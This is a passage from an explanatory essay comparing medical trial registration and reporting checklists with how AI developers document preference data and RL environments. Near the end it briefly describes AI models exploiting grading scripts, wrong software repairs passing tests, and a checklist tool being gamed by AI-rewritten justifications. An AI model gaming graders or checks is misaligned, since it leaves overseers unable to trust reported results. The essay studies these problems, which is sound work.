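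The estimates also include changes that researchers disclosed. The reviewers had wanted to exclude these because they are little cause for concern. For example, a team might discover during a trial that a questionnaire is unreliable, replace it and explain this in the paper. But 57 of the 89 articles didn't report whether any of the studies they checked had disclosed their changes, so the reviewers had to count every discrepancy. Where the information was available, only 4% to 19% of the studies with a discrepancy had disclosed one. If that is typical, excluding disclosed changes would lower the estimates only slightly.

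An undisclosed change counts as selective reporting only if the results influenced it. Between 49% and 66% of the discrepancies in the meta-analysis favoured statistically significant results, but this range is hard to interpret because outsiders often can't see the result of the omitted outcome. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, noted that in some checks the direction of the change could not be determined for as many as half of the trials. Shang and colleagues counted an omitted outcome as a change in favour of significance because they assumed it had probably failed, so their method presupposed part of what they were trying to find out.

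Studies with a discrepancy were, if anything, slightly less likely to contain significant results than studies without one, which suggests that many discrepancies come from carelessness. But *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes an analysis of 389 trials in which a third had changed a registered primary outcome, and those trials reported larger effects than the rest. The discrepancies probably reflect both poor record-keeping and deliberate selection, but nobody has measured the proportions well.

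Discrepancy counts can also miss selective reporting. A team that registers after seeing its data can register its most successful outcome, and a later check will find no discrepancy. This may be why Jones, Keil and colleagues found a median discrepancy rate of 31% across all 27 studies they reviewed, but 41% across those that used only prospectively registered outcomes. The later meta-analysis could not confirm the pattern, because only four articles allowed a direct comparison and their combined estimate was very imprecise.

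Trial teams can also avoid a discrepancy by registering a vague outcome. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a reanalysis of one trial using eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio ranged from 0.23, a very large benefit, to 0.94, almost none. A team that had registered only "bleeding" could have reported any of the eight without contradicting its entry. Registering several primary outcomes gives a team similar freedom. Mathieu and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,178 trials with results on ClinicalTrials.gov, in which 20% had more than two primary outcomes and 5% had more than five.

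### Writing to the journals

Most research on outcome switching has counted discrepancies long after publication. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), at the University of Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, tried to correct them as they appeared. In *COMPare*, they checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They took each trial's planned outcomes from a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they couldn't find one, from the registry. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the paper declared the change, as the CONSORT guideline requires.

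By this standard 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies, and the team sent the journals a letter about each one.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 20 | 16 |
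| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 5 | 5 |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 2 | 2 |

The figures for *Annals* and *The BMJ* are based on very few trials. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to print a letter, by which time many doctors would have read the original paper and stopped thinking about it. Across all five journals, the letters led to one formal correction of a trial's outcomes, in *The BMJ*.

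Editors gave several reasons for not acting. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but the 67 papers included 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial. *JAMA* regarded inaccurate registry entries as mainly a problem for the registries. The *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and the registry. That comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial, and it is easy to get wrong. By the team's account, the journal's editors disputed one finding because they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment.

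The editors of *Annals* made a more substantial objection, writing that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They are right that a rigid plan can make a trial worse, but CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes as long as they report the change. The editors also preferred protocols to registry entries, which they considered too vague and outdated to use as a standard. However, none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial. One paper said its protocol was available on request, but when the team asked, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

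COMPare's headline figure exaggerates how many trials could mislead a doctor. It treats every outcome alike, so a trial that omits one minor blood test counts as misreported. More worryingly, 13 of the 67 trials (19%) left out at least one planned primary outcome. The *New England Journal*, which rejected every letter, did best on primary outcomes, with 27 of 28 correctly reported. Its papers reported secondary outcomes, which often include side effects, much less accurately.

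### Results that never arrive

When a trial has no published results, readers have nothing to compare with its registry entry. The FDA found that 29.6% of the trials very likely covered by the reporting law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March 2026, it asked more than 2,200 companies and researchers to comply voluntarily, citing over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not completed the registry's quality review.

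The law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* that the FDA didn't say which period its figure for missing results covered, so the figure can't be used to tell whether reporting is getting better or worse. FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Some surely do, but a count of missing results doesn't distinguish suppressed results from those that, for example, a university department forgot to submit by the deadline.

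The agency can do more than send reminders. It can send a pre-notice, which gives the sponsor a chance to correct the problem, follow it with a formal notice of noncompliance, and then impose a fine. The maximum fine is $10,000 for all the violations in a single proceeding, according to the law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The agency can also fine the sponsor up to $10,000 a day until it corrects the violation, according to RAPS's *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*. At the full daily rate, a year's delay would cost $3.65 million.

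In practice the FDA seldom gets past the first step. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026, or fewer than 20 a year, and 8 formal notices. The agency's own enforcement table, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, listed five companies, a foundation and two doctors in mid-2026, and showed no fine for any of them. That October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

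The FDA may send few formal notices because most sponsors post their results once warned, or because it rarely follows up. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines thought enforcement was too weak and petitioned the agency to send at least 250 pre-notices a year, be stricter with sponsors who ignored them, and fine those who still refused (FDA, 2024). The agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but would not commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

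### Who compares the entry with the paper?

Peer review is the obvious time to catch a switched outcome, because the authors can still fix the paper. Mathieu and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2012, and of the 676 who had recently reviewed a trial, only 232 (34%) had looked at its registry entry. The others most often said the manuscript gave no registration number or they had no time. About a quarter of them didn't think the registered information was useful, and 13 people assumed the journal had already checked.

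The true share may have been even lower. Only 37.5% of the people invited gave usable answers, and many of the reviewers worked for prestigious journals, where awareness of registration is probably higher.

Reviewers also disagreed about whose job the comparison was. About 31% named the academic editor, 26% the managing editor and 25% the peer reviewer. Some editors leave the task to readers or registries, so a paper could reach publication without anyone making the comparison.

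Reviewers may skip the registry because checking it is inconvenient. *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)* (Jones, Adams and colleagues, 2022) tested whether giving them the information would help. Thirteen medical journals started, at different times, to send reviewers a sheet of registry data with each manuscript. The study found no improvement in the match between registered and published outcomes. The estimated difference was −6%, slightly in the wrong direction, with a 90% confidence interval from −27% to 15%. This is the most direct test of the idea, though the interval is wide enough that a modest benefit remains possible.

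A more demanding approach is to assign one reviewer to compare the manuscript with its registration. *Discrepancy review* tested whether journals could feasibly do this, not whether it reduces selective reporting.

These results show that registration helps people detect selective reporting but does not always prevent it. The FDA could identify 3,000 trials with missing results only because their sponsors had registered them. COMPare found no public protocol from before the trial for 38 of the 67 trials it checked, so the registry was the main public record of what the researchers had planned for those trials.

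Whether registration prevents researchers from switching outcomes depends on what they expect to happen if they do. In the 2012 survey, about 34% of reviewers consulted the registry, and 20% of those who did said they had advised against acceptance when they found a discrepancy. Suppose a paper with a switched outcome goes to two reviewers who behave like the average respondent and act independently. As a rough estimate, the chance that at least one checks the registry is 1 − 0.66², or about 56%, but the chance that at least one checks it and then advises against acceptance is only about 13%. The editor may overrule that advice, and the authors can submit the paper elsewhere. A company whose trial has failed on its planned outcome may consider that risk worth taking.

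Blanco and colleagues propose requiring authors to state the dates of registration and first enrolment in the abstract, with a link to the registry entry, and having editors verify the dates instead of relying on reviewers. This would expose most late registrations in a minute or two. Switched outcomes would take longer to find, because someone would still have to compare the entry with the paper and decide whether both describe the same measurement.

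## Do reporting checklists make reports more complete?

Even a team that registers on time and reports the outcome it promised can leave out details that readers need to judge the result. Medical journals have used reporting guidelines to try to fix this since the 1990s. Trial reports have become more complete over that time, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the guidelines. The clearest benefit appeared in a small experiment in which an expert checked what authors had written.

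### How a guideline is made

The CONSORT guideline for randomised trials first appeared in 1996. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe the latest update in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. They collected published criticisms of the previous version and research on what biases trials, and drew up a list of possible changes. They then ran a Delphi survey, in which participants rate proposals over several rounds. The first round had 317 participants, mostly statisticians and other specialists in research methods, but also 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives. Thirty invited experts discussed the results over two days in March 2023, and a smaller group settled the wording. The update took about five years, from January 2020 to April 2025.

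CONSORT now has 30 items and a diagram showing how many patients entered the trial, how many left it and how many were included in the analysis. A companion paper, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, gives the reason for each item and examples of good reporting. The table lists four of the items.

| Item | What authors must report | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | "Important changes to the trial after it commenced", with reasons | Switching to a more favourable outcome without telling readers |
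| 18 | "Mechanism used to implement the random allocation sequence" | Staff finding out which treatment comes next and steering healthier patients towards the new drug |
| 21b | "Definition of who is included in each analysis" | Quietly leaving out patients who stopped taking the drug |
| 27 | "All harms or unintended events in each group" | Reporting the benefits without the side effects |

SPIRIT, a companion guideline to CONSORT, covers trial protocols. Chan, Boutron and colleagues (2025) updated it in *SPIRIT 2025 statement*. According to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a protocol sets out the trial's rationale, aim, methods, organisation and ethical considerations, and SPIRIT gives the minimum it should contain. The SPIRIT and CONSORT groups also matched the wording of many items, which makes it easier to compare a trial's plan with its report.

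### When a journal endorses a checklist

The largest body of evidence compares journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that don't. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trial reports in endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of completeness. They were 81% more likely to explain adequately how the researchers had concealed upcoming treatment assignments, but no better at describing the treatments themselves.

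Only five of the differences were statistically significant, but the reviewers had set a strict threshold of 1%. With 27 tests at that level, chance alone would produce about 0.27 significant results on average, so five are unlikely to be luck. But none of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the differences could also arise because endorsing journals attract more careful researchers or have stricter editors. The reviewers also had a stake in the result, since three of the five had led the development of CONSORT and a fourth worked on its research staff.

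Turner and colleagues counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT if it had published a supportive editorial, recommended the guideline in its instructions to authors, or required a completed checklist. A journal could do all three without anyone reading the checklists. Turner and colleagues wanted to account for whether editors enforced the guideline but found too little information.

Trial reports have become more complete, but recent ones still leave out many CONSORT items. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check 21,041 open-access trial reports against the 2010 version of CONSORT. Reports published between 1966 and 1990 covered 27% of the items, compared with 34% in the 1990s and 57% from 2010 onwards. The timing is consistent with CONSORT having helped, but journals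 also introduced registration rules in this period, and research methods changed.

The reports were least complete where readers most need the information. Almost all of them (96%) explained the scientific background, but only 16% described how the researchers had concealed treatment assignments, and 2% said where to find the protocol. Reports of FDA-regulated trials were no more complete than others. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because experts who reviewed a sample of the model's judgments considered 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong. The model also read only the main article, so it missed details published elsewhere.

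Requiring authors to submit a completed checklist seems to be a weak safeguard too. In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (2018), Blanco, Biggane and colleagues examined 12 trials from three journals that publish the authors' checklists. Six of the trials needed a special version of CONSORT, for example because they had randomised whole groups of patients, but none of those six teams used one. Only one of the other six papers included everything marked as reported on its checklist. In another, the authors ticked the item on concealing assignments but wrote only that someone had picked a card "blindly" for each participant, which doesn't show whether staff could have known or influenced the assignment. Twelve papers are too few to estimate how common such problems are, but all of them had passed peer review with their checklists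 attached.

### When someone checks it

Randomised trials have tested two kinds of checking, with different results. The cheaper kind relies on peer reviewers. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested it at seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*. For a random half of the manuscripts, reviewers received an email asking them to check for ten important and often neglected CONSORT items. The published papers in that half adequately reported 69.3% of the items, against 66.6% in the other half. The difference of 2.7 percentage points could easily be chance (95% interval −2.6 to 8.0). A parallel trial with protocols and SPIRIT items found 46.1% with the reminder and 45.6% without it.

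Similarly, in the PRE-REPORT study, sending registry data to reviewers did not improve the agreement between registered and published outcomes. Reviewers may already be short of time, and some editors worry that checking a list would distract reviewers from judging the research.

Having a specialist check manuscripts is more expensive, but it made reports more complete in one randomised trial. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) randomised 24 manuscripts submitted to *BMJ Open*. Twelve went through normal peer review. For the other twelve, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well also checked each manuscript against eight core items and listed what was missing. The editor sent this list to the authors with the reviewers' comments. After revision, the checked manuscripts adequately reported 7.0 of the eight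 items on average, compared with 5.7 in the control group. The difference was 1.4 items (95% interval 0.3 to 2.6) after adjustment for the manuscripts' initial completeness.

That is a large improvement, but the estimate is fragile. Editors rejected three papers in each group after review, so these had no revised version to score. The researchers gave each one eight minus its original score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported paper is a kind of success. A paper that began with two adequate items therefore counted as having six. In a sample of 24, such a choice can noticeably change the result. The trial also involved only one journal and one checker.

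Still, the checking took an average of 87 minutes per paper. A journal that sends 500 trials a year to reviewers would need about 725 hours, which is less than half of one full-time job. The checking probably worked better than the reminder because authors received specific requests from the editor and had to answer them. During the study, Blanco and colleagues also noticed that editors at *BMJ Open* sometimes sent trials for review without the compulsory checklist, so even the requirement to submit one needed someone to enforce it.

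### Guidelines for medical AI

Researchers have adapted several medical guidelines for AI. CONSORT-AI covers reports of trials that test an AI system on patients or clinicians, and SPIRIT-AI covers the protocols for such trials. TRIPOD+AI covers studies of models that predict a diagnosis or the course of a disease. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that develop, adapt or evaluate large language models in medicine, and it includes items on prompts and model updates.

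*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* introduced CONSORT-AI in September 2020. CONSORT-AI adds items to the standard CONSORT checklist, such as "State which version of the AI algorithm was used". Other items cover how researchers handled poor-quality input, whether they analysed the system's errors, and how outsiders can get access to the system or its code.

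*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* is an early audit of 65 trials. The typical report contained 90% of the guideline's items. But only 10 of the reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI, and only 3 of the 52 journals explicitly endorsed or required it, so most of these teams evidently wrote fairly complete reports without much pressure from the guideline. The reports were weakest on the items specific to AI, including the version of the algorithm.

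Reporting looks worse in trials of generative AI. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports, nearly all about language models.

| What the report should contain | Reports that covered it fully |
|---|---|
| Version of the AI system | 17 of 74 (23%) |
| Analysis of the system's errors | 27 of 74 (36%) |
| Access to the system or its code | 31 of 74 (42%) |
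| Handling of poor-quality or missing input | 0 of 72 |

Ko and colleagues' strict scoring probably explains part of the contrast with the earlier audit. To get full credit for reporting the version, for example, a team had to name it and say whether it had changed during the trial and whether earlier studies had used the same one. Some of the gaps also come from the guideline itself. It was written with systems such as image classifiers in mind, where poor-quality input might be a blurred scan, and it is less clear what would count as poor quality for a chatbot.

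Ko and colleagues also point out that CONSORT-AI doesn't cover the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), the sampling settings or how researchers accessed the model. A team could therefore complete the checklist and still leave out what others would need to repeat the test. Safety evaluations depend on the same details. A checklist for them would need revising far more often than CONSORT, whose last two versions are 15 years apart. AI researchers have drafted their own lists, including datasheets for datasets, and STREAM and evaluation cards for evaluations.

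### The machine learning conferences' checklist

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. NeurIPS, one of the largest, made authors complete a reproducibility checklist in 2019. By 2024 the checklist had 15 questions, and *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) lists them. The questions include whether the paper's claims match its results, whether it gives enough detail to reproduce the experiments, and whether it reports error bars. Another question, which would matter for preference data, is whether a paper that used crowdworkers includes the full instructions they received and details of their pay.

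Authors answer each question on the NeurIPS checklist with yes, no or not applicable, and justify each answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist before review and asks reviewers to consider the answers, according to the instructions reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). It also publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper.

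Only 34% of reviewers said the answers to the first version had been useful for evaluating a submission, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the 2019 programme. Papers with "yes" answers to many of the questions were more likely to be accepted, but this may be because careful researchers write better papers. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) describes a similar pattern at language-processing conferences. Papers there were accepted less often if their authors had given the same answer to every question, and the researchers inferred that reviewers were judging the papers themselves rather than rewarding "yes" answers.

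Many authors fill in the checklist carelessly. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a leading language-processing conference. Authors who answer no to a question are asked to explain why. Of 2,074 such explanations in the main track, 45% were blank or no longer than ten words. Length is a crude test of care, because ten words can be enough to explain that a study used no human participants. Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness. In 15.5% of main-track papers, authors answered no to a general question, such as whether they had used any datasets or software, and then yes to a more specific question that depended on it. (The paper's abstract gives 6%.) Jinnath and Zhao didn't measure whether the checklist had improved the papers.

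*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that someone who invented their results could still tick every box, so the checklist "verifies intention, not execution".

AI could make checking less work. At NeurIPS 2024, Goldberg and colleagues let authors use a language model to compare their checklist answers with their papers before submission. Authors volunteered 234 papers. Of the 78 who answered a later survey, more than 70% found the tool useful and 35 described specific changes they would make. Authors ran 40 papers through the tool twice, and NeurIPS reported that they had changed at least one answer in 22 of them. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows what these authors would have fixed without the tool. The tool was also easy to game, since having an AI model rewrite the justifications raised scores with no change to the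 paper.

A checker that runs the code is harder to fool. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a trial of this approach on 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X conference. For each table and figure, the papers' authors listed the command that would reproduce it and how closely the numbers should match. An AI agent then tried to reproduce the results, and human reviewers decided which problems to raise with the authors. Papers with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings.

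The agent's checks succeeded for 48 of 133 results. Most of the 85 failures didn't require the authors to do anything. For example, a check might fail because it needs private data that they can't release. Reviewers raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and mismatches between the code and the paper. The authors fixed or explained all 20 to the reviewers' satisfaction, although some results were still not reproduced. The trial was small and had no control group, but as in the *BMJ Open* experiment, authors received specific requests they couldn't ignore. It also caught problems that reading the paper would not have revealed.

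### Complete reports of poor studies

A report can satisfy every item on a checklist even if the study was badly designed. Hopewell and colleagues state that CONSORT doesn't include advice on how to design or analyse a trial, and that nobody should use it to score a trial's quality. Researchers could test an antidepressant for one week, which is too short to learn much, and report the trial perfectly. Full reporting would at least let readers see how short the trial was.

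Selective reporting is harder to see. Suppose a developer tests a model's responses to 200 dangerous requests under each of twenty configurations, and the true rate of harmful replies is 5% in all of them. If the results are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one configuration will produce five or fewer harmful replies, at most half the true rate. The developer can then publish only that test, with its model version, system prompt, sampling settings and error bars, and truthfully answer yes to the NeurIPS questions about experimental detail and statistical significance.

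None of the 15 NeurIPS questions is about whether the authors chose their main measure before seeing the results. Under CONSORT, authors should report unplanned outcomes and analyses, but the COMPare team found that they often failed to do so. A checker who has only the finished report can't tell that nineteen other tests took place. The checker would also need a plan the developer registered beforehand, or access to the developer's records.

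## How are preference data and RL environments documented?

Outsiders seldom have a plan or the developer's records for the data that shape a model's behaviour, so they rely on whatever description the developer publishes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their preference data in some detail in 2022 and 2023, but their later documents contain far less. Even less information seems to be public about the RL environments they use.

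### Datasheets

Researchers already have a reporting guideline for datasets. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. In the datasheet, the dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what others should and shouldn't use it for, and who will distribute and maintain it. A later format, the data card, covers a dataset's origins and ethical implications, according to *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024).

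The most important facts in a datasheet for preference data are who the annotators were, what instructions they received, where the prompts came from, how many judgments the annotators made and which judgments the developer discarded. A datasheet normally describes a finished dataset, so, like CONSORT, it doesn't commit anyone to a choice in advance.

### What developers disclose about preference data

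*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) compared what five companies had disclosed about how they aligned six families of models. Chalkidis searched the companies' papers, technical reports and system cards up to August 2025 for answers to ten questions, such as how the company hired its annotators and whether it filtered their judgments. The table gives the fullest answers for each family.

| Model family | Annotators and instructions | Prompts and amount of data | Filtering |
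|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | About 40 contractors, with demographics and the full instructions (2022) | Mainly prompts from users; about 51,000 prompts | Removed duplicates, personal information and very long prompts |
| Anthropic Claude | US crowdworkers, with demographics and excerpts from the instructions (2022) | Annotators wrote the prompts; about 160,000 comparisons | Dropped the weakest preferences |
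| Meta Llama | Entry tests, possibly for other annotators; no number or demographics (2023) | Annotators wrote the prompts; about 1.4 million comparisons | Dropped pairs of similar replies |
| Google Gemini | General statements about diversity | General statement about covering safety policies; no amount | Not stated |
| Google Gemma | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Alibaba Qwen | Labelling criteria, but nothing on recruitment | A method for choosing varied prompts, possibly for other data; no amount | Not stated |

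Almost all the detail about preference data comes from early papers. Chalkidis found no description of how OpenAI recruited annotators, chose prompts or filtered the results for GPT-4 and its successors. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that outside platforms manage the people who compare outputs, but it did not say how many people there are or how the platforms choose them. For Llama 4, Meta wrote only that it combined human data from vendors with synthetic data.

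Chalkidis suggests several reasons besides secrecy why developers say little about preference data. Their reports now focus on new abilities and test results, and the methods for collecting preferences may not have changed enough to be worth describing again. Models also produce much of the data that people used to supply. With Llama 3, Meta acknowledged that most of its training data came from models.

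These findings describe what the companies published, and their internal records may be much better. One person did all the reading. The companies may have disclosed more since August 2025.

Two early projects show why the details matter. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI tended to turn down annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). OpenAI said openly that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. Anthropic did not select annotators this way, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. More than half of OpenAI's annotators lived in Southeast Asia, and all of Anthropic's lived in the United States. Someone who combined the two datasets without knowing this would mix the opinions of OpenAI's researchers with those of loosely instructed US annotators.

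OpenAI also changed its instructions to annotators between training and testing. Annotators prioritised helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A reader who had seen only the evaluation instructions would misunderstand which behaviour the training data rewarded.

Some public datasets include more detail. PRISM, a collection of rated conversations, includes demographic information about each annotator. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) describes this as rare in public preference data. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons and records how strong each preference was and how long the annotator took.

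Developers often merge preference datasets, which makes the labels harder to interpret. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one open mixture, which has about 796,000 examples from eight sources. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in three of the sources, which make up 45% of the examples. Other sources reflect the views of human annotators or Reddit users. A useful datasheet for the mixture would name the judge for each source.

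Releasing the data lets outsiders check things that no datasheet covers. Of the five companies, only Anthropic has released preference data from any of these model families. Obi and colleagues classified 6,501 examples from that dataset by the main value each one expressed. About 37% concerned seeking information and 31% wisdom or knowledge, while only 3% concerned justice or the rights of people and animals. The team analysed rejected replies as well as chosen ones, so these figures reflect the dataset's subjects more than the annotators' preferences. Anyone who disagrees with the classification can download the data and redo it.

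### When the exclusion rule changes the answer

A developer that publishes its annotators' judgments may already have removed some of the annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the effect of such removals on PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

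Some of the inconsistencies were extreme. One annotator gave a score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to nearly the same request in different words. In PRISM, where annotators sometimes rated the same exchange more than once, one person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Most annotators were more consistent. In a comparison of only three pairs of PluriHarms prompts with the same meaning, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

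The size of the shift in average ratings is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, filtering moved them by over 13 points, but the results section gives 13.19 points as the gap between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. If each half supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

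Either way, the more consistent annotators considered the prompts more harmful. A company could therefore make its data stricter or more lenient through a rule that looks like routine quality control. A drug company would have similar leeway if it could decide, after seeing the results, whether to count the patients who stopped taking the pills.

The more strictly filtered data are not necessarily better. Depending on how researchers measure consistency, someone who rates nearly every prompt at 100 could look very consistent, which might explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on the filtered data would behave better. They also point out that most widely used preference datasets don't allow this kind of check, because the same person seldom rates the same reply twice.

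### The annotators' working conditions

Even consistent annotators may share a bias that comes from their work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people under prolonged strain, for example from reading distressing material, may start to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. A model trained on their choices might then validate a distressed user when it should suggest getting help.

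Suppose 20% of judgments come from people under such strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The share of all judgments favoring that reply then rises by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15), for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions won't remove this shift.

Training can enlarge it. Developers commonly use the judgments to train a reward model, which predicts what annotators would prefer, and then train the main model to earn high scores from it. A penalty keeps the main model close to its earlier behaviour. In the standard mathematical model of this process, a 53% preference corresponds to a score advantage of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by

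e^(0.12/*λ*)

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty. If *λ* is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Shared working conditions can also make annotators' judgments correlated, which reduces the information a large workforce provides. Suppose 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. By the usual formula for clustered data, this correlation increases the variance of the average judgment by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

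All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan to test it but have no results yet, and most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. Their most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for comforting replies grows as they see more distressing content. Outsiders can't test this because public datasets usually omit what each annotator had seen earlier, how long they had been working and whether they had taken breaks. A developer could record these details with little effort and summarise them in the datasheet.

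### What a dataset entry could fix in advance

A registry entry for preference data could be modeled on those used in medicine. Suppose a company wants to teach a model how cautious to be about medication doses. It plans to have 200 annotators compare 5,000 pairs of replies, with four people judging each pair, so each person makes 100 judgments. Before collecting any data, it files the following entry.

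| Item | What the company commits to | Later choice that would become visible |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 50 adults from each of four named countries, hired through one vendor | Adding people from the country whose answers suit the company |
| Screening | A pass mark of 75% on 20 practice pairs, with the answers attached | Raising the pass mark until annotators agree with the company |
| Instructions | The full text, including what to do when safety and helpfulness conflict | Collecting data under several sets of instructions and keeping one |
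| Prompts | 5,000 questions drawn at random from a dated log, without duplicates | Dropping questions on which people preferred the less cautious reply |
| Repeats | 20 of each person's pairs shown again a week later, with the order of replies randomised | Leaving out the check if people turn out to be inconsistent |
| Exclusions | Removing anyone who reverses more than 6 of the 20 repeated judgments | Trying several cut-offs |
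| Combining judgments | A majority of the remaining judgments, with ties counted and dropped | Breaking ties in the direction the company prefers |
| Working conditions | A log of session lengths, breaks and distressing prompts | Omitting a change in preferences during long sessions |

Ghafouri and colleagues list repeats and a random order among the features a dataset needs before anyone can test whether its preferences are stable.

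The number of repeats deserves as much attention as the cut-off. Someone who clicks at random will reverse about half of the repeated judgments. Suppose a careful annotator reverses 15%. With a 30% cut-off and 20 repeats, the rule catches about 94% of random clickers and wrongly removes about 2% of careful annotators. With five repeats, it catches 81% of random clickers and wrongly removes 16% of careful annotators. A company that fixed the cut-off but not the number of repeats would still have considerable control over which annotators it kept.

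Without the entry, the company could try two sets of instructions, three cut-offs and two rules for ties, then publish whichever of the 12 versions of the dataset produced the model it liked best. Trying many versions is a legitimate way to improve a product, and it misleads readers only if the company then presents the chosen version as a neutral measurement of what people prefer. The entry should therefore allow pilots and later changes, as CONSORT does, provided that the company dates each change and reports how many versions it tried.

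### What users of an RL environment need to know

In an RL environment, a grader's verdict replaces the annotator's preference. A developer that buys an environment would want to know where the tasks came from, how the grader works, how often it is wrong and what tricks can fool it. The developer would also need to know whether the tasks overlap with the tests it will later use to measure the model. A reader judging the finished model needs the same information.

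Graders can err by rewarding a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors in automatic graders. Some of the studies examined graders from benchmarks (standard tests of a model's ability), but developers use similar graders in training.

| Grader | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Rules that compare a maths answer with an answer key | At least 99% of accepted answers were right, but the rules rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average |
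| A language model judging maths answers | It accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of right ones |
| Tests that check repairs to software | For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an attacker allowed several attempts found a wrong repair that passed |
| Software tests written by a language model | 62% were defective and rejected the correct repair |
| Scripts that grade how AI agents use tools | Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22% across 13 leading models |

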